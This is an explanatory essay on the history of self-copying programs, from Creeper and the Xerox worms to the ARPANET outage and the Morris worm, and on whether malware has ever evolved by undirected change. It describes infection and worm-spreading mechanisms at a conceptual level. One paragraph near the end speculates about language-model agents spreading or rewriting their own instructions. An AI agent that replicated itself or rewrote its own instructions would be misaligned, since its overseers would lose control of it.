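# Designed computer worms, the missing wild-evolved malware, and what they show about unplanned replication

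## Replicating programs and what would count as an unplanned one

Computer viruses and worms are programs that copy themselves, usually onto machines without the owners' consent. According to Chen and Robert's *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms*, Bob Thomas wrote an early one, Creeper, at the engineering firm BBN in 1971, and it moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In the five decades since, such programs have made billions of copies. InternetNews' *A Sobering Report on Viruses* (2006) says that one mail-filtering company, Postini, blocked 1.2 billion emails carrying the Sober worm in about four weeks at the end of 2005.

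Living things that copy themselves in large numbers, with occasional errors, evolve. Yet nobody has credited a famous outbreak of malware (malicious software) to evolution. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) put the number of new malicious programs in 2007 at over 700,000 and wrote that, as far as they knew, humans had engineered all the new viruses. Whether this is true of every case depends partly on what counts as evolution and what counts as an unplanned program.

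### How viruses and worms copy themselves

*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a virus as a segment of machine code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, that copies itself into larger host programs. When a user starts an infected game, for example, the computer usually runs the virus's instructions before the game's own. Those instructions search the disk for an uninfected program, add the virus's code to it, and then start the game, which runs as normal. When anyone runs the newly infected program, it infects another in the same way. Some viruses stay in memory after the host has finished and infect other programs as the user opens them. Many also mark each infected file to avoid infecting it twice. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) gives a made-up example in which the mark is the number 1234567 on the first line. A document can also be a host if the program that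 opens it carries out instructions stored inside. Macro viruses, written in the scripting language of an office program such as Microsoft Word, spread this way.

A worm is a self-copying program that runs on its own, without a host program, and moves between machines over a network. It finds another machine's address and sends a copy there, either by exploiting a flaw in that machine's software or as an email attachment that somebody opens. The copy then does the same. Cohen insisted on distinguishing worms from viruses, because a virus, as he defined it, infects other programs with "a possibly evolved copy of itself", while a program that only travels through a network does not infect other programs.

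For the purposes of evolution the difference matters less than what viruses and worms share. Both are replicators. A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to appear, where the copies can do the same. Spafford objected that a virus is not really the agent of its own reproduction, since the computer does all the work, much as the blueprints for a photocopier do not build photocopiers. That seems right, but it does not matter for the definition, which only asks that the code bring the copying about. (Genes do not copy themselves unaided either.)

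The definition covers many programs besides malware. In *Virology 101*, a demonstration written at Bell Laboratories, McIlroy pointed out that almost everybody already has a self-reproducing program, because a file-copy program can copy itself. His smallest example is an eight-byte, one-line script that calls the copy program on the script's own file. Spafford likewise noted that editors, compilers and backup tools meet some definitions of a virus. These programs are replicators in a sense, but their users know what they do and generally control the copying. A backup tool clearly does not qualify as unplanned replication, which means self-copying that no person designed or asked for.

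### What evolution requires of a program

Evolution by natural selection has three conditions. Things must copy themselves, the copies must differ in ways that they pass on to their own copies (heritable variation), and some variants must leave more copies than others. Iliopoulos and colleagues call these replication, variation and differential fitness. The biologists' formulas that Godfrey-Smith compares in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) have much the same core.

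CIH, a real virus that infected programs on Windows 95, came close to meeting all three by accident. A random corruption altered code that it did not need for copying. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that the altered version could still replicate and that most antivirus scanners missed it. These scanners look for a known sequence of bytes, which the corruption had changed.

As a made-up example, suppose every copy makes five new ones and then disappears, and scanners delete 90% of the original's new copies but only 10% of the variant's. Each original then leaves 0.5 survivors per round, and each variant leaves 4.5. Starting with 1,000 originals and one variant, there are about 31 originals and 1,845 variants after five rounds. This would happen even if nobody had chosen the change. Iliopoulos and colleagues do not give figures for how far the real variant spread, so we can only infer its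 advantage over the original from the scanners' failure, though the inference is fairly safe.

They also distinguish changes in how a virus looks from changes in what it does, such as discovering a new flaw to exploit, and argue that without changes in behaviour there can be no differences in reproductive success. This is true against a defence that monitors behaviour, which would catch every variant alike, but not against a scanner that matches bytes, as their own CIH example shows. A change in appearance can be enough for selection to act on, even if it only helps the virus escape notice.

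Godfrey-Smith's version of the conditions does not require exact copying, only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals. Variation need not be random either, and he sees no theoretically important divide between natural and artificial selection. The ordinary history of malware meets these conditions. Programmers modify an existing virus, scanners delete some versions and miss others, and the missed versions become common. Spafford considered the same process, including variants that differ by two or three instructions, and denied that it was evolution, because programmers made the changes.

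Most of this disagreement is about what the word means. Malware clearly changed under selection, but where the changes came from is an open question. Godfrey-Smith himself allows that selection may explain less when something directs the variation. The condition of interest is therefore undirected change, meaning change that nobody chose for its effect, such as a copying error. Wild-evolved malware is malware that gained new abilities through undirected change and selection while spreading among ordinary users' machines, not in a laboratory or a collection.

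### Three separate questions

Someone who asks whether malware ever evolved could be asking any of these:

1. Did a replicator ever arise from code that did not replicate?
2. Did a designed replicator ever change without anyone intending it, and keep spreading?
3. Did such changes ever accumulate into a new ability?

The answers can differ. The corrupted CIH is evidence for accidental change in a designed replicator, but it provides almost no evidence on the other questions. Its ancestor was already a virus, and the variant's only new ability was to go unrecognised.

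Spafford overstated the programmer's role by not separating new abilities from other kinds of change. He wrote that programmers are the only source of change to computer viruses, which looks right for new abilities in 1994 but is too strong for all change. His own article describes two strains of a Macintosh virus that interact to form infections unlike either parent. No programmer made these offspring, though they were usually "sterile", in his word, so little could come of them.

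The question about origins also has a hard case that predates the first well-known viruses. On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET became unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981) reconstructed the failure in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*. The machines that relayed traffic, called IMPs, regularly sent out short reports on the state of their links. Each report carried a sequence number, which ran from 0 to 63 and then started again. An IMP that received a report compared its number with the last one it had accepted from the same sender. If the new report was later, the IMP kept it and sent a copy to every neighbour; otherwise it threw the report away. In this way a report reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second and then stopped spreading.

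Because the numbers wrapped around, the designers had to define "later" on a circle. Number n was later than m if n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or if n < m and m − n > 32. On the day of the outage, failing hardware seems to have dropped bits from a stored report numbered 44 (101100 in binary), producing a second version numbered 40 (101000) and a third numbered 8 (001000). The network checked its messages for such errors, but an IMP that had to resend a report rebuilt it from tables in memory, which had weaker protection. By the rule, 44 was later than 40, 40 later than 8, and 8 later than 44. Whichever version an IMP had accepted last, another of the three counted as newer, so the IMPs went on copying them indefinitely. Restarting an IMP did not help, because its neighbours promptly sent the reports back. The engineers ended the outage by patching the IMPs to ignore everything from the reports'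 original sender.

This case is closer to an accidental change in a designed replicator than to a replicator arising from inert code. An ordinary report already caused copies of itself, and the copies did the same, so it arguably fitted the definition before anything went wrong. The engineers had designed both the copying and a way for it to stop, which the dropped bits removed. A stricter reader could say that a message that dies out after one pass is not a replicator at all. Either way, a small fault was enough because the copying machinery was already there. McIlroy's script can likewise be only eight bytes long because it relies on an existing copy program. If unplanned replicators do arise, systems full of general-purpose copying machinery seem like the most likely place.

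### Designed replicators that misbehaved

Many well-known worm accidents involved programs that were written to replicate, so they are not examples of unplanned replicating programs. John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote worms at Xerox from 1979 to find idle machines for useful computing. They gave the worms limited lifetimes and a special packet that would kill every copy, but one still ran out of control overnight and crashed several computers. The Morris worm of 1988 did damage that its author apparently did not intend. The first version of Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, picked its targets with a random-number generator that started from the same value on every machine. All copies therefore probed the same list of addresses, and the worm spread slowly.

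In all of these cases, somebody designed the program to copy itself, and the surprise was how fast, how far or how harmfully it did so. One way to tell them from unplanned replication is to ask whether the copying would have happened without the mistake. Code Red would have copied itself even better without its faulty generator, whereas the endless copying on the ARPANET would never have started without the dropped bits.

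A bug like Code Red's is not heritable variation either, because its author put it into the program before release. Every copy inherited the same bug, so there were no differences between copies for selection to act on.

### Evidence for a given specimen

The best evidence of a replicator's origin is evidence of who wrote it, such as source code found with a suspect, a confession, or a conviction. A court convicted Robert Morris in 1990, and Sophos' *Sober tops charts* (2005) names Sven Jaschan, a convicted German teenager, as the writer of the worm Netsky-P. When the author is unknown, the code often shows signs of design. Code Red checked the date to determine its next action and defaced English-language sites with a written message, and neither behavior looks like the work of chance. The lack of a known author is weak evidence about a replicator's origin. To show that a replicator arose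 from code that did not replicate, someone would need the parent code, a demonstration that it could not copy itself, and the change that enabled it to do so.

A conviction establishes who wrote the original program, but not where each later variant came from. Finding that out requires comparing the variant with its ancestor. The ARPANET engineers, for example, first suspected a clock running too fast. Then they noticed that the three reports were identical except for their numbers, and that in binary each number differed from the next by one bit. Rosen could not quite rule out that bits had been added rather than dropped, but either would be a hardware fault rather than a deliberate change.

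Accidental changes are harder to tell from deliberate ones in malware, because people make small, seemingly pointless edits to get past scanners, and the corruption of CIH had the same effect. A few changed bytes in code the virus doesn't need could have either origin. Damage that would serve no programmer's purpose, such as a stretch of unrelated data in the middle of a routine, suggests an accident, while a coherent repair suggests a person. A week after the first version of Code Red, another appeared that seeded its random number generator with a varying value. It infected over 359,000 machines in 14 hours, about eighteen times the average hourly rate of its predecessor, which took six days to infect 200,000. Chen and Robert conclude that somebody apparently fixed the program. The change itself supports this, because replacing a constant with a working source of variation is an obvious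 step for a programmer and a very unlikely copying error. The infection counts alone would also be consistent with a beneficial mutation.

There must also be evidence that the altered version spread. Finding the same damage in copies from several unrelated machines would show that the change had passed from copy to copy, whereas one damaged file on one disk shows only a copying error.

Accumulation is the hardest standard to meet. It requires a series of variants, each descended from the last through changes nobody chose, ending in one that can do something the designed ancestor could not. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a biological example, a laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli* that became able to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, an adaptation that took many mutations. They knew of nothing comparable in malware, only a hint and some failed attempts to build it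 deliberately. If a programmer had edited any of the variants, the series would no longer show what undirected change could do alone. An evolved virus might also attract little study. Frozen Evolution's *Biological evolution through natural selection can only occur in sufficiently complex systems* suggests that viruses on networks could spontaneously evolve to do less damage, and analysts have less reason to collect and take apart a harmless program.

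## Three readings of a record without wild-evolved malware

Nobody has documented a series of accidental changes that gave a virus or worm in the wild a new ability. There are three main explanations. The design reading is that replicators on real networks need a designer both to create them and to improve them. The medium reading is that malware could evolve in principle, but machine code and exact copying prevent it. The partial-evolution reading is that undirected change and selection did happen in malware, but weakly and with small effects.

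The readings overlap somewhat. Someone could believe both that brittle code stopped most viruses from evolving and that a few kinds evolved a little anyway. The readings are worth separating mostly because they lead to different expectations about what happens when the code or the network changes.

### The design reading

The viruses that Spafford reviewed in 1994 looked adapted to their surroundings. There were "species" suited to particular machines, some had camouflage, and one virus, DenZuk, searched for copies of another, Brain, and overwrote them. Spafford denied that viruses had evolved any of this themselves, and his argument has roughly four steps:

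1. Programmers made every change to what viruses do, usually to make them harder to find.
2. Some viruses vary their own appearance, but a person wrote the pattern of variation, and it never alters their function.
3. Few viruses contain superfluous code, so a virus that loses a part will probably stop working.
4. Someone could conceivably program a virus to evolve, but it would be many orders of magnitude larger than most host programs and probably larger than the operating system. It might never run on enough machines to evolve.

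Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, gives another reason why random mutation would be a bad strategy for a computer virus. Most mutations in biological viruses also fail, but these viruses produce so many offspring that some succeed. A randomly altered computer virus would most likely crash its host program, and the user would notice. The user would then presumably clean the whole machine, removing the healthy copies along with the failed mutant.

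There is also some evidence that copying errors are not the main source of variants. *The Evolution Theory of Malware and Our Thought*, a set of slides by Seak from the Chinese security company Antiy Labs, attributes the many variants of the malicious program Rbot to the disclosure of its code. If copying errors were the main source, the number of variants should depend on how many copies a program makes, and publishing the source code should make little difference. The slides don't give counts from before and after the disclosure, so this is suggestive at best.

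The weakest step is the one about size, where Spafford assumed that a virus would have to carry its own machinery for evolving. He also mentioned that background radiation causes mutations in living things, and copying errors could do the same in a virus without adding a byte to it. Thomas Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* described a self-copying program of 80 instructions, stored in 80 bytes, that evolved into tens of thousands of different self-copying forms. The smallest viruses Spafford described were about 200 bytes long. Ray's result suggests that size was never the real obstacle, though it does not show that an 80-byte virus could evolve on a PC, because his program ran on a simulated computer, Tierra, which supplied the mutations and used a language he had designed to tolerate them.

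### The medium reading

Ray, a biologist, built Tierra in the early 1990s to study evolution. He wrote that viruses and worms are "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". He explained that ordinary machine code is brittle. Virtually none of the possible programs in it work, so a random change to a working program almost certainly breaks it.

Ray redesigned two features of machine code to get around this: the size of the instruction set and the way jumps are addressed. Many processors use 32-bit instructions, so mutation could produce 2³² (about 4.3 billion) different instructions, counting the numbers they contain. Ray gave Tierra 32 instructions, which falls between DNA's 64 codons and the 20 amino acids they code for. An ordinary jump instruction gives the exact numeric location of the code to run next, so an error that inserts an extra instruction in between can make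 the jump land in the wrong place. In Tierra, a jump goes to the nearest stretch of code with a matching pattern, which it can still find if the code has moved a bit.

Ray was not certain that brittleness made real machines safe. His most urgent reason for using a simulated computer was that evolving machine code might lead to viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. He added that brittleness might make this worry moot. This seems a sensible way to treat an unlikely but very harmful outcome.

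Iliopoulos and colleagues, who first presented their argument at the Virus Bulletin conference in 2008, turned the diagnosis into a prediction:

1. Malware already has replication and selection, so what it lacks is the right kind of variation.
2. Variation is only useful if a sizeable share of changes are neutral, meaning that they leave the ability to copy as it was. Improvements are rare, and a lineage often has to go through several neutral changes before it finds one.
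3. In ordinary machine code the neutral share is far too small, fractions of a percent where they think 10–40% would be ideal.
4. Time is not a bottleneck, because computer viruses reproduce much faster than bacteria.

So if somebody writes malware in a form that allows enough neutral change, and there are weaknesses for it to exploit, complex adaptive behaviour becomes "an expected result rather than an improbability".

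They also proposed getting around brittle code by varying whole functions instead of bytes. They describe a piece of malware as a set of functions M₁ to M_N and add an evolutionary function, EF, which occasionally picks up working code from the surrounding system. After some generations the set is {M₁, …, M_N, EF, N₁, …, N_m}, where N₁ to N_m are the acquired functions. A borrowed function already works, so adding it should break the program less often than altering a random byte would. This answers Spafford's point about size reasonably well, because the operating system supplies most of the material and the virus does not have to carry it. However, Iliopoulos and colleagues did not measure how often such additions are neutral. Somebody would also have to write EF, so its first success would be malware designed to evolve, not malware that started evolving by accident.

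The estimate that malware could match the roughly 31,500 generations of the *E. coli* experiment "within weeks at most" looks too optimistic for most of the viruses that existed. Doing so in three weeks would require a new generation about every minute. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues reported in *Fighting Computer Viruses*, an account of research at IBM in the 1990s, that a successful new virus typically took months or even years to gain a foothold, because people mostly passed infected programs along by hand. A generation per minute is plausible only for malware that can spread without waiting for a person to act.

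A looser form of the medium reading emphasizes the network. In 1995, according to a record at Elon University, the artificial-life researcher Chris Langton predicted that the world's digital systems would soon be complex enough to support "a staggering diversity of autonomously evolving programs". Sixteen years later, Iliopoulos and colleagues thought that self-evolving malware had yet to appear. This is some evidence against the idea that a complex environment is sufficient, but hardly any against Ray's view, since programs still ran mostly as brittle machine code.

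Agapow (1996), *Computational Brittleness and the Evolution of Computer Viruses*, is harder to reconcile with Ray's view. Agapow compared sequences from working programs and concluded that programs are far less brittle than people had expected. He thought a virus was unlikely to evolve from nothing, but considered it feasible for existing viruses to evolve. (He had titled a 1993 paper *Computer Viruses: The Inevitability of Evolution?*) His method is fairly indirect. Resemblances between working programs might show that one could change gradually into another, but they might also come from shared compilers and libraries. In either case, they don't show how often a random error leaves a particular virus working. If Agapow was right, though, brittleness cannot be the main explanation for the missing malware, and the medium reading has to rely on exact copying instead.

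### The partial-evolution reading

David Chess worked on antivirus research at IBM when macro viruses were becoming the most widespread kind. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, he agreed with Ray about machine code but disagreed about what that implied for viruses in general. He compared a machine-language virus to an eggshell, which barely bends before it cracks, and a macro virus to an egg-shaped lump of clay, which changes shape when pressed. Macro languages allow comments and other text that does not affect copying, and many macro viruses consist of several macros, only some of which spread the virus. An error can therefore destroy part of the virus and leave a different virus that still works.

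Chess had real specimens of such variants, but he used a made-up virus with two macros to argue that selection could favour one of them. One macro copies the virus whenever a user opens a document, and the other shows a silly message whenever a user closes a document in March. Every March, people who see the message install antivirus software, and the virus nearly dies out. Now suppose someone with an infected machine installs an ordinary package of macros, and one happens to have the same name as the message macro and overwrites it. The virus copies its macros by name, so from then on it carries the harmless macro instead. The new strain spreads as well as the old one but no longer announces itself in March, so it should do better in the long run. No one chose the change for this effect, and the virus's descendants inherit it.

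Chess's other example was a real virus, DZT, which could lose one of its two macros and keep spreading. The remaining macro would outcompete the complete virus if a widely used antivirus program recognised only the lost one, but Chess did not report that this had happened. So he had good evidence for accidental heritable change, but again only a plausible argument for selection. This gap in the evidence is not very large, since scanners did miss some accidental variants, as with CIH.

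In both examples the virus benefits from losing something that gave it away. Accidents can remove such a feature fairly easily, but a new way to spread would take many coordinated changes. Chess noted that accidental evolution would not rewrite a virus's code in detail, as evolution did in Tierra, and he expected that people would still write the most significant new viruses on purpose. He thought the accidents would mainly produce many more variants than there would otherwise have been, and more work for antivirus companies.

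### When programmers supply the changes

Some writers say that malware evolves even if programmers make all the changes. Ackley (2000), in *Real artificial life*, argued that having people in the loop "does not necessarily change the qualitative nature of the evolutionary process", because nobody is in charge of a sufficiently large and distributed system. The makers of early PCs left out the protections that larger shared computers had because there were essentially no viruses in the wild, and viruses then spread on those PCs. Leonard Adleman (2017), who advised Cohen's doctoral work on viruses, went further in *Memes*, grouping computer data with genes and ideas as things that reproduce, mutate and evolve by Darwinian laws. He added that the data still depend on people to build the computers.

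The best evidence for this view concerns selection. Kephart and colleagues at IBM had collected infection reports from several hundred thousand PCs since 1990. Until 1992, viruses that infect program files and those that infect the boot sector (the part of a disk that a computer runs when it starts) were rising at about the same rate. Then the file viruses almost disappeared. The researchers thought the cause was Windows 3.1, which crashed readily when a typical file virus was present, so users had to remove the virus even if they didn't know they had one. Boot viruses coexisted with Windows 3.1 and kept increasing until Windows 95, which stopped most of them from spreading. At least the first of these shifts looks like a side effect of an upgrade that people wanted for other reasons.

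The WildList, a regular list of malware that its contributors had found in the wild, provides weaker evidence. In *On the Evolution of Malware Species*, Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou (2012) sorted its entries into families by name. The ten largest families made up 38% of the entries in July 1993 and 77% in January 2010. They concluded that malware has to mutate quickly to survive, by which they mostly mean that its programmers have to keep releasing new versions. But the list does not count infections, and a family with many named versions gets many entries however rare each version is. Sorting by name also cannot show whether a new version came from a programmer's edit or an accident.

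Seak looked at a similar record and concluded that malware has no tendency to evolve by itself, because people supply the variation and the environment eliminates the failures. A record of programmers' changes provides almost no evidence about undirected change, but it narrows the possible explanations for the missing wild-evolved malware. If an operating-system upgrade could nearly wipe out a whole class of viruses, a general lack of selection is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, there were too few useful accidental variants to select from, or people overlooked them.

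### Where the readings part

The readings disagree first about whether people engineered every case. Iliopoulos and colleagues believed that people had engineered all the new viruses of 2007, while Chess attributed virtually all of the 70 or so variants of one macro virus, NPAD, to simple corruption. These claims are compatible if an accidental variant doesn't count as a new virus. An accidental variant would contradict the design reading only if it could do something its ancestor could not.

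Ray and Agapow differ more substantively on how much random change code survives. Ray thought it survives almost none, and Agapow thought considerably more. *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, a later dissertation, presents evidence that ordinary software, including compiled programs, often keeps working after small random changes. Both sides could be right about different programs. Chess pointed out that machine-language viruses tend to be small, with nearly every byte necessary, which is not true of most ordinary software.

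The answer matters more or less depending on how many errors occurred. As a rough model:

working variants = copies made × share of copies with an error × share of errors that the program survives

Suppose, for illustration, that a virus makes a billion copies and one in a million contains an error, which gives 1,000 damaged copies. If 0.5% of those still work, there are 5 working variants, and if 30% do, there are 300. A brittle virus with a high error rate could therefore produce as many variants as a robust one with a low error rate. Chess wrote only that corruption of macro viruses happened "surprisingly often", which doesn't give a number to use in the formula.

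It is also unclear whether anyone would have noticed an evolved case. Chess described one way accidental variants did get attention. If a file contained an unfamiliar variant, a careful antivirus program could not safely repair the file and had to ask the user to send a copy to the vendor. Better detection could make new variants less likely to be noticed. Kephart and colleagues could recognise dozens of related viruses from a single 20-byte sequence, and a scanner that reports only the family will stop an accidental variant without anyone learning that it was new.

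The readings lead to different expectations about language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as running code or sending messages. Kephart and colleagues expected software agents to send and open mail by themselves, and thought viruses could then spread orders of magnitude faster. That would mean more copies and shorter generations, but not necessarily better variation. The medium reading gives a stronger reason to expect a difference, because an instruction in plain English will often still work after a few of its words change. A defender of the design reading could reply that an agent which rewrites its own instructions chooses the change for its effect, as a programmer would, so the change is directed even if no person asked for it.

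## Network replicators from Creeper to the Morris worm

The people who wrote the early network programs, or others who took the programs apart, described what the code was supposed to do. Their descriptions let us compare the plan with what happened, which is much harder for most later malware.

### Creeper and Reaper

The original version of Creeper, which usually comes first in lists of computer viruses, did not multiply. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe it as a demonstration program by Bob Thomas for machines running the Tenex operating system. It would start to print a file, stop, find another Tenex machine, open a connection, and move itself there along with its files and current state. Then it started running again on the new machine, so it used only one machine at a time.

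Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version of Creeper that sometimes also replicated itself. A companion program, Reaper, moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. *Q&A with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper "Virus"* also credits Tomlinson with Reaper.

Thomas's version of Creeper could not have evolved, even in principle, because it only moved. It had one successor at each step, so there were never two variants for selection to act on. If a move damaged the program, the result would be one damaged Creeper or none. Tomlinson's version copied itself and could have produced competing variants. Reaper also removed some of the copies, so this version met more of the conditions for evolution. Shoch and Hupp mention no variants or accidents with either version, though they warn that their history is probably not complete or fully accurate.

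### ANIMAL and PERVADE

John Walker made a game copy itself because he was tired of mailing tapes. He writes in *The Animal Episode* that he was working for a large engineering company with a Univac mainframe when, in April 1974, he wrote a version of ANIMAL, a game in which the program asks questions to guess which animal the player has in mind. Other Univac sites wanted it, and he had to write a magnetic tape for each of them. In January 1975 he wrote PERVADE, a routine that any program could call to distribute itself.

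While the player answered questions, PERVADE ran as a separate process and checked every directory the player could access. If a directory had no copy of ANIMAL, or an older one, PERVADE put the current version there. Other users found the game in shared directories and ran it too. Eventually somebody with special privileges would play, and the game would copy itself into the system library, where everyone could run it. It also spread between sites on tapes they exchanged for other reasons. About a week after Walker released it in San Francisco, it was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C. Several people told him that Univac's own software distribution tapes contained it, but he never confirmed this.

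Walker intended all of this spread, but he seems not to have planned a fairly harmless side effect of a little-known Univac feature. If a user typed only the name of a directory, the system ran whichever program had arrived there most recently. Engineers near Washington started some of their programs this way, and ANIMAL was now often the newest program in the directory. Someone who wanted to run a thermal design program might be asked to think of an animal instead.

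The copying stopped in 1976, when Univac released a new operating system that changed the format of the tables PERVADE read to decide where it could safely write. PERVADE now found no suitable directories and did nothing, though the game still worked. Univac had designed the change before Walker wrote PERVADE, so it was not a countermeasure. Walker says a programmer could easily have adapted the routine, but nobody did.

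This was a small natural test of evolution. A change in the environment disabled copying on every converted machine. A modest edit would have restored it, but there is no sign that any copy acquired that edit by accident. I would not expect one to, since the episode lasted about a year and reading a new table format probably takes several coordinated changes.

Later stories about ANIMAL are much less reliable. In March 1985, A. K. Dewdney's column in *Scientific American* repeated an account of a second version that copied itself twice per game, replaced the original everywhere, and deleted itself on a set date. Walker says his colleagues only proposed such a program. He pointed out to them that one surviving original, perhaps on an archive tape, could start the spread again, and that a program that copies itself without limit is more likely to survive than one that deletes itself.

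Karla Jennings's 1990 book *The Devouring Fungus* wrongly places the invention of the game ANIMAL at Dartmouth College and says the game filled up disks. Walker's program didn't, because it overwrote its old copies. The same passage says that some early viruses were accidents, design flaws that copied themselves until they choked the computer's memory. This could describe unplanned replication, and it would be important if true. But Walker found no usable citation to an original source in the book, and its errors about ANIMAL are a reason to doubt its other claims.

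### The Xerox worms and the ARPANET collapse

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had over 100 Alto computers on a local network, and at night many of them ran nothing but a memory test. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as one large machine. Shoch and Hupp (1980), in *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, called the part of a worm on each computer a segment. A worm recruited a new segment as follows:

1. A running segment sent a query to one machine after another, in order of address, until one replied that it was idle.
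2. The segment asked the idle machine to restart over the network and to load its program from the segment.
3. The segment sent a copy of the program that it was itself running. The new machine ran some start-up code, for example to establish its own machine number, and joined the worm.
4. All the segments regularly exchanged status messages. If one went silent, the others treated it as dead, and one of them looked for a replacement.

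The recruiting was supposed to stop when the worm had its planned number of segments.

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines to exercise this mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of Altos that had apparently crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one, the test ran briefly before the worm took over the machine, loaded its program and crashed it again. Nobody could tell which machines still had working segments, and some candidates were in locked rooms. The special packet for killing every copy worked, but 100 crashed Altos remained around the building. They could not respond to the network, so somebody had to restart each one by hand.

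Shoch and Hupp speculated that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved, so its start-up code no longer ran properly. This fits the symptoms well, since a new segment would crash before it could join, and the worm, still one segment short, would go on to the next machine.

This was most likely a broken replicator rather than a changed one, because the copies that crashed could not make further copies, so something else must have been sending them. The damage may have hit the start-up code of a segment that had already finished using it. That segment would have kept running normally, but it would have sent out the program as it stood in its own memory, so all its copies would have inherited the fault, for exactly one generation.

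Suppose two live segments are trying to add a third. If every new copy crashes its machine, the number of live segments stays at two, and it takes 100 attempts to crash 100 machines. If the copies had worked and the number of segments had doubled each round, there would have been 128 segments after six rounds. Shoch and Hupp's description suggests the first process, in which the same few segments keep producing copies that fail.

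Shoch and Hupp wrote, however, that "some number" of segments were still trying to replicate. If several live segments were all sending out bad copies, then either the same damage occurred several times, or it passed through at least one copy that started successfully. The latter would be a heritable change in a working replicator, though a change for the worse. They do not report recovering the damaged code or comparing the segments that survived, so it isn't possible to rule out such a change.

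Either way, the events of that night largely fit Nachenberg's argument against random mutation, because the response to the crashes also stopped the healthy copies.

Worms could also outgrow their limits without any damage to the code. If somebody disconnected the middle of the network cable, each segment of a two-segment worm would lose contact with the other and start a replacement on another machine. Reconnecting the cable would then leave four segments where there should have been two. Shoch and Hupp added more error checks and a separate program to detect runaway growth. After the initial test period the worms ran flawlessly, one of them for over a month.

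The ARPANET collapse of October 1980 is a borderline case, but it comes closest to unplanned replication among the early network programs, because the network kept copying the damaged messages. IMP 50, the machine that had issued the original message, was off the network during the outage, so nothing was supplying new originals. Copies of the versions numbered 40 and 8 kept their numbers, so the errors were heritable. However, the cycle needed all three versions of the message to continue, and none could displace the other two for good. According to Rosen, restarting all the IMPs at the same moment would have ended the problem instantly. The planned repair changed the rule for which message is later from n − m ≤ 32 to n − m < 32. Because 40 and 8 differ by exactly 32, 40 would no longer count as later than 8, and the cycle would break.

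### The Morris worm

Robert Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when his worm began to spread on 2 November 1988. According to the court opinion in *United States v. Morris*, reprinted in *case study hacking cyber law 03* (2010), his goal was to demonstrate the inadequacy of security on computer networks. He wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, but it drew a great deal within hours because infected machines slowed down or stopped working under the load of many copies.

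*The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) and *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describe the worm's code in detail. The worm entered a machine through a debugging feature of the mail program, through a flaw in the service that gives out information about users, or by using guessed passwords and trust relationships between some machines. It then sent over a short program, which the target compiled and ran. This program connected back to the infecting machine and fetched the main part of the worm, which had one version for Sun 3 workstations and another for VAX computers. The new copy then began looking for more machines to infect.

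Morris had included a check to limit the number of copies on each machine:

1. A new copy tried to connect to a fixed port on its own machine, where an older copy might be listening.
2. If an older copy answered, the two exchanged random numbers. Whether the sum was odd or even determined which of them had to quit.
3. The loser set a flag but did not quit immediately. It first collected its lists of machines and users, tried the obvious passwords, and tried about ten words from a built-in dictionary.

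One copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check and never took part in a later one. Spafford called these copies "immortal". He thought the rule was probably there to stop defenders from putting a fake worm on the port, which would have made real ones quit. (Popular accounts sometimes say that the worm copied itself onto an infected machine every seventh time it received the answer that a copy was already there. In the code that Spafford analysed, the new copy was already running on the machine when it made the check.)

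As a rough example, suppose a new copy arrives on a machine every five minutes, and a copy that loses the draw takes half an hour to quit. If every copy took part in the check, there would be about seven copies at any time, including one winner and the six most recent losers. With the one-in-seven rule, 12 of the 84 copies that arrive in seven hours never quit. Adding the current winner and about five losers that are still finishing gives 18 copies. After 14 hours there would be 30, and the number would keep rising until the machine failed or somebody intervened.

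Assuming a constant rate of arrival probably understates how many copies arrived. Eichin and Rochlis thought that a machine with several copies would spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies, so arrivals would have sped up as more machines filled with copies.

They also emphasised timing faults in the check. If several copies reached a clean machine within roughly 5 to 20 seconds of each other, none found a listener, so they all tried to become one. One succeeded, and the others permanently stopped checking. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers could time out, with the same result. Every extra copy slowed the machine further, so the check was most likely to fail where there were already too many copies. In the example above, the immortal copies take about three and a half hours to equal all the others in number. This suggests that the one-in-seven rule was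 enough to defeat the check overnight, but timing faults and slow quitting could have mattered more in the first few hours.

Spafford inferred that the worm's author did not understand how it would spread, since someone who didn't care would have had no reason to include limits. This seems right and matches the stated aim of avoiding attention. Eichin and Rochlis considered the reinfection critical to the worm's "failure", because the load made people notice it and fight back. Researchers at Berkeley had a first set of countermeasures less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery.

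Immortal copies survived longer than the others, but natural selection could not spread the trait because their offspring did not inherit it. Each new copy made its own one-in-seven draw. If immortality had passed from parent to copy, immortal lineages would have come to dominate the infected machines. The worm stored its original program files in memory and sent those, whereas a Xerox segment sent the program it was running. Damage to the running part of a Morris copy would therefore normally have ended with that copy, although an error in the stored files could have been passed on.

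An accidental variant of the worm might have gone unnoticed. Spafford had three reverse-engineered versions, which agreed in all but the most minor details, but he pointed out that nobody had coordinated a comparison of specimens from different sites. He was worried that an attacker might have released a special version on purpose, but a version with a few corrupted bytes could have escaped notice in the same way. In David Gerrold's novel *When Harlie Was One*, which Spafford cites for an early use of the word "virus", noise on a phone line mutates a self-copying program so that the cure stops working.

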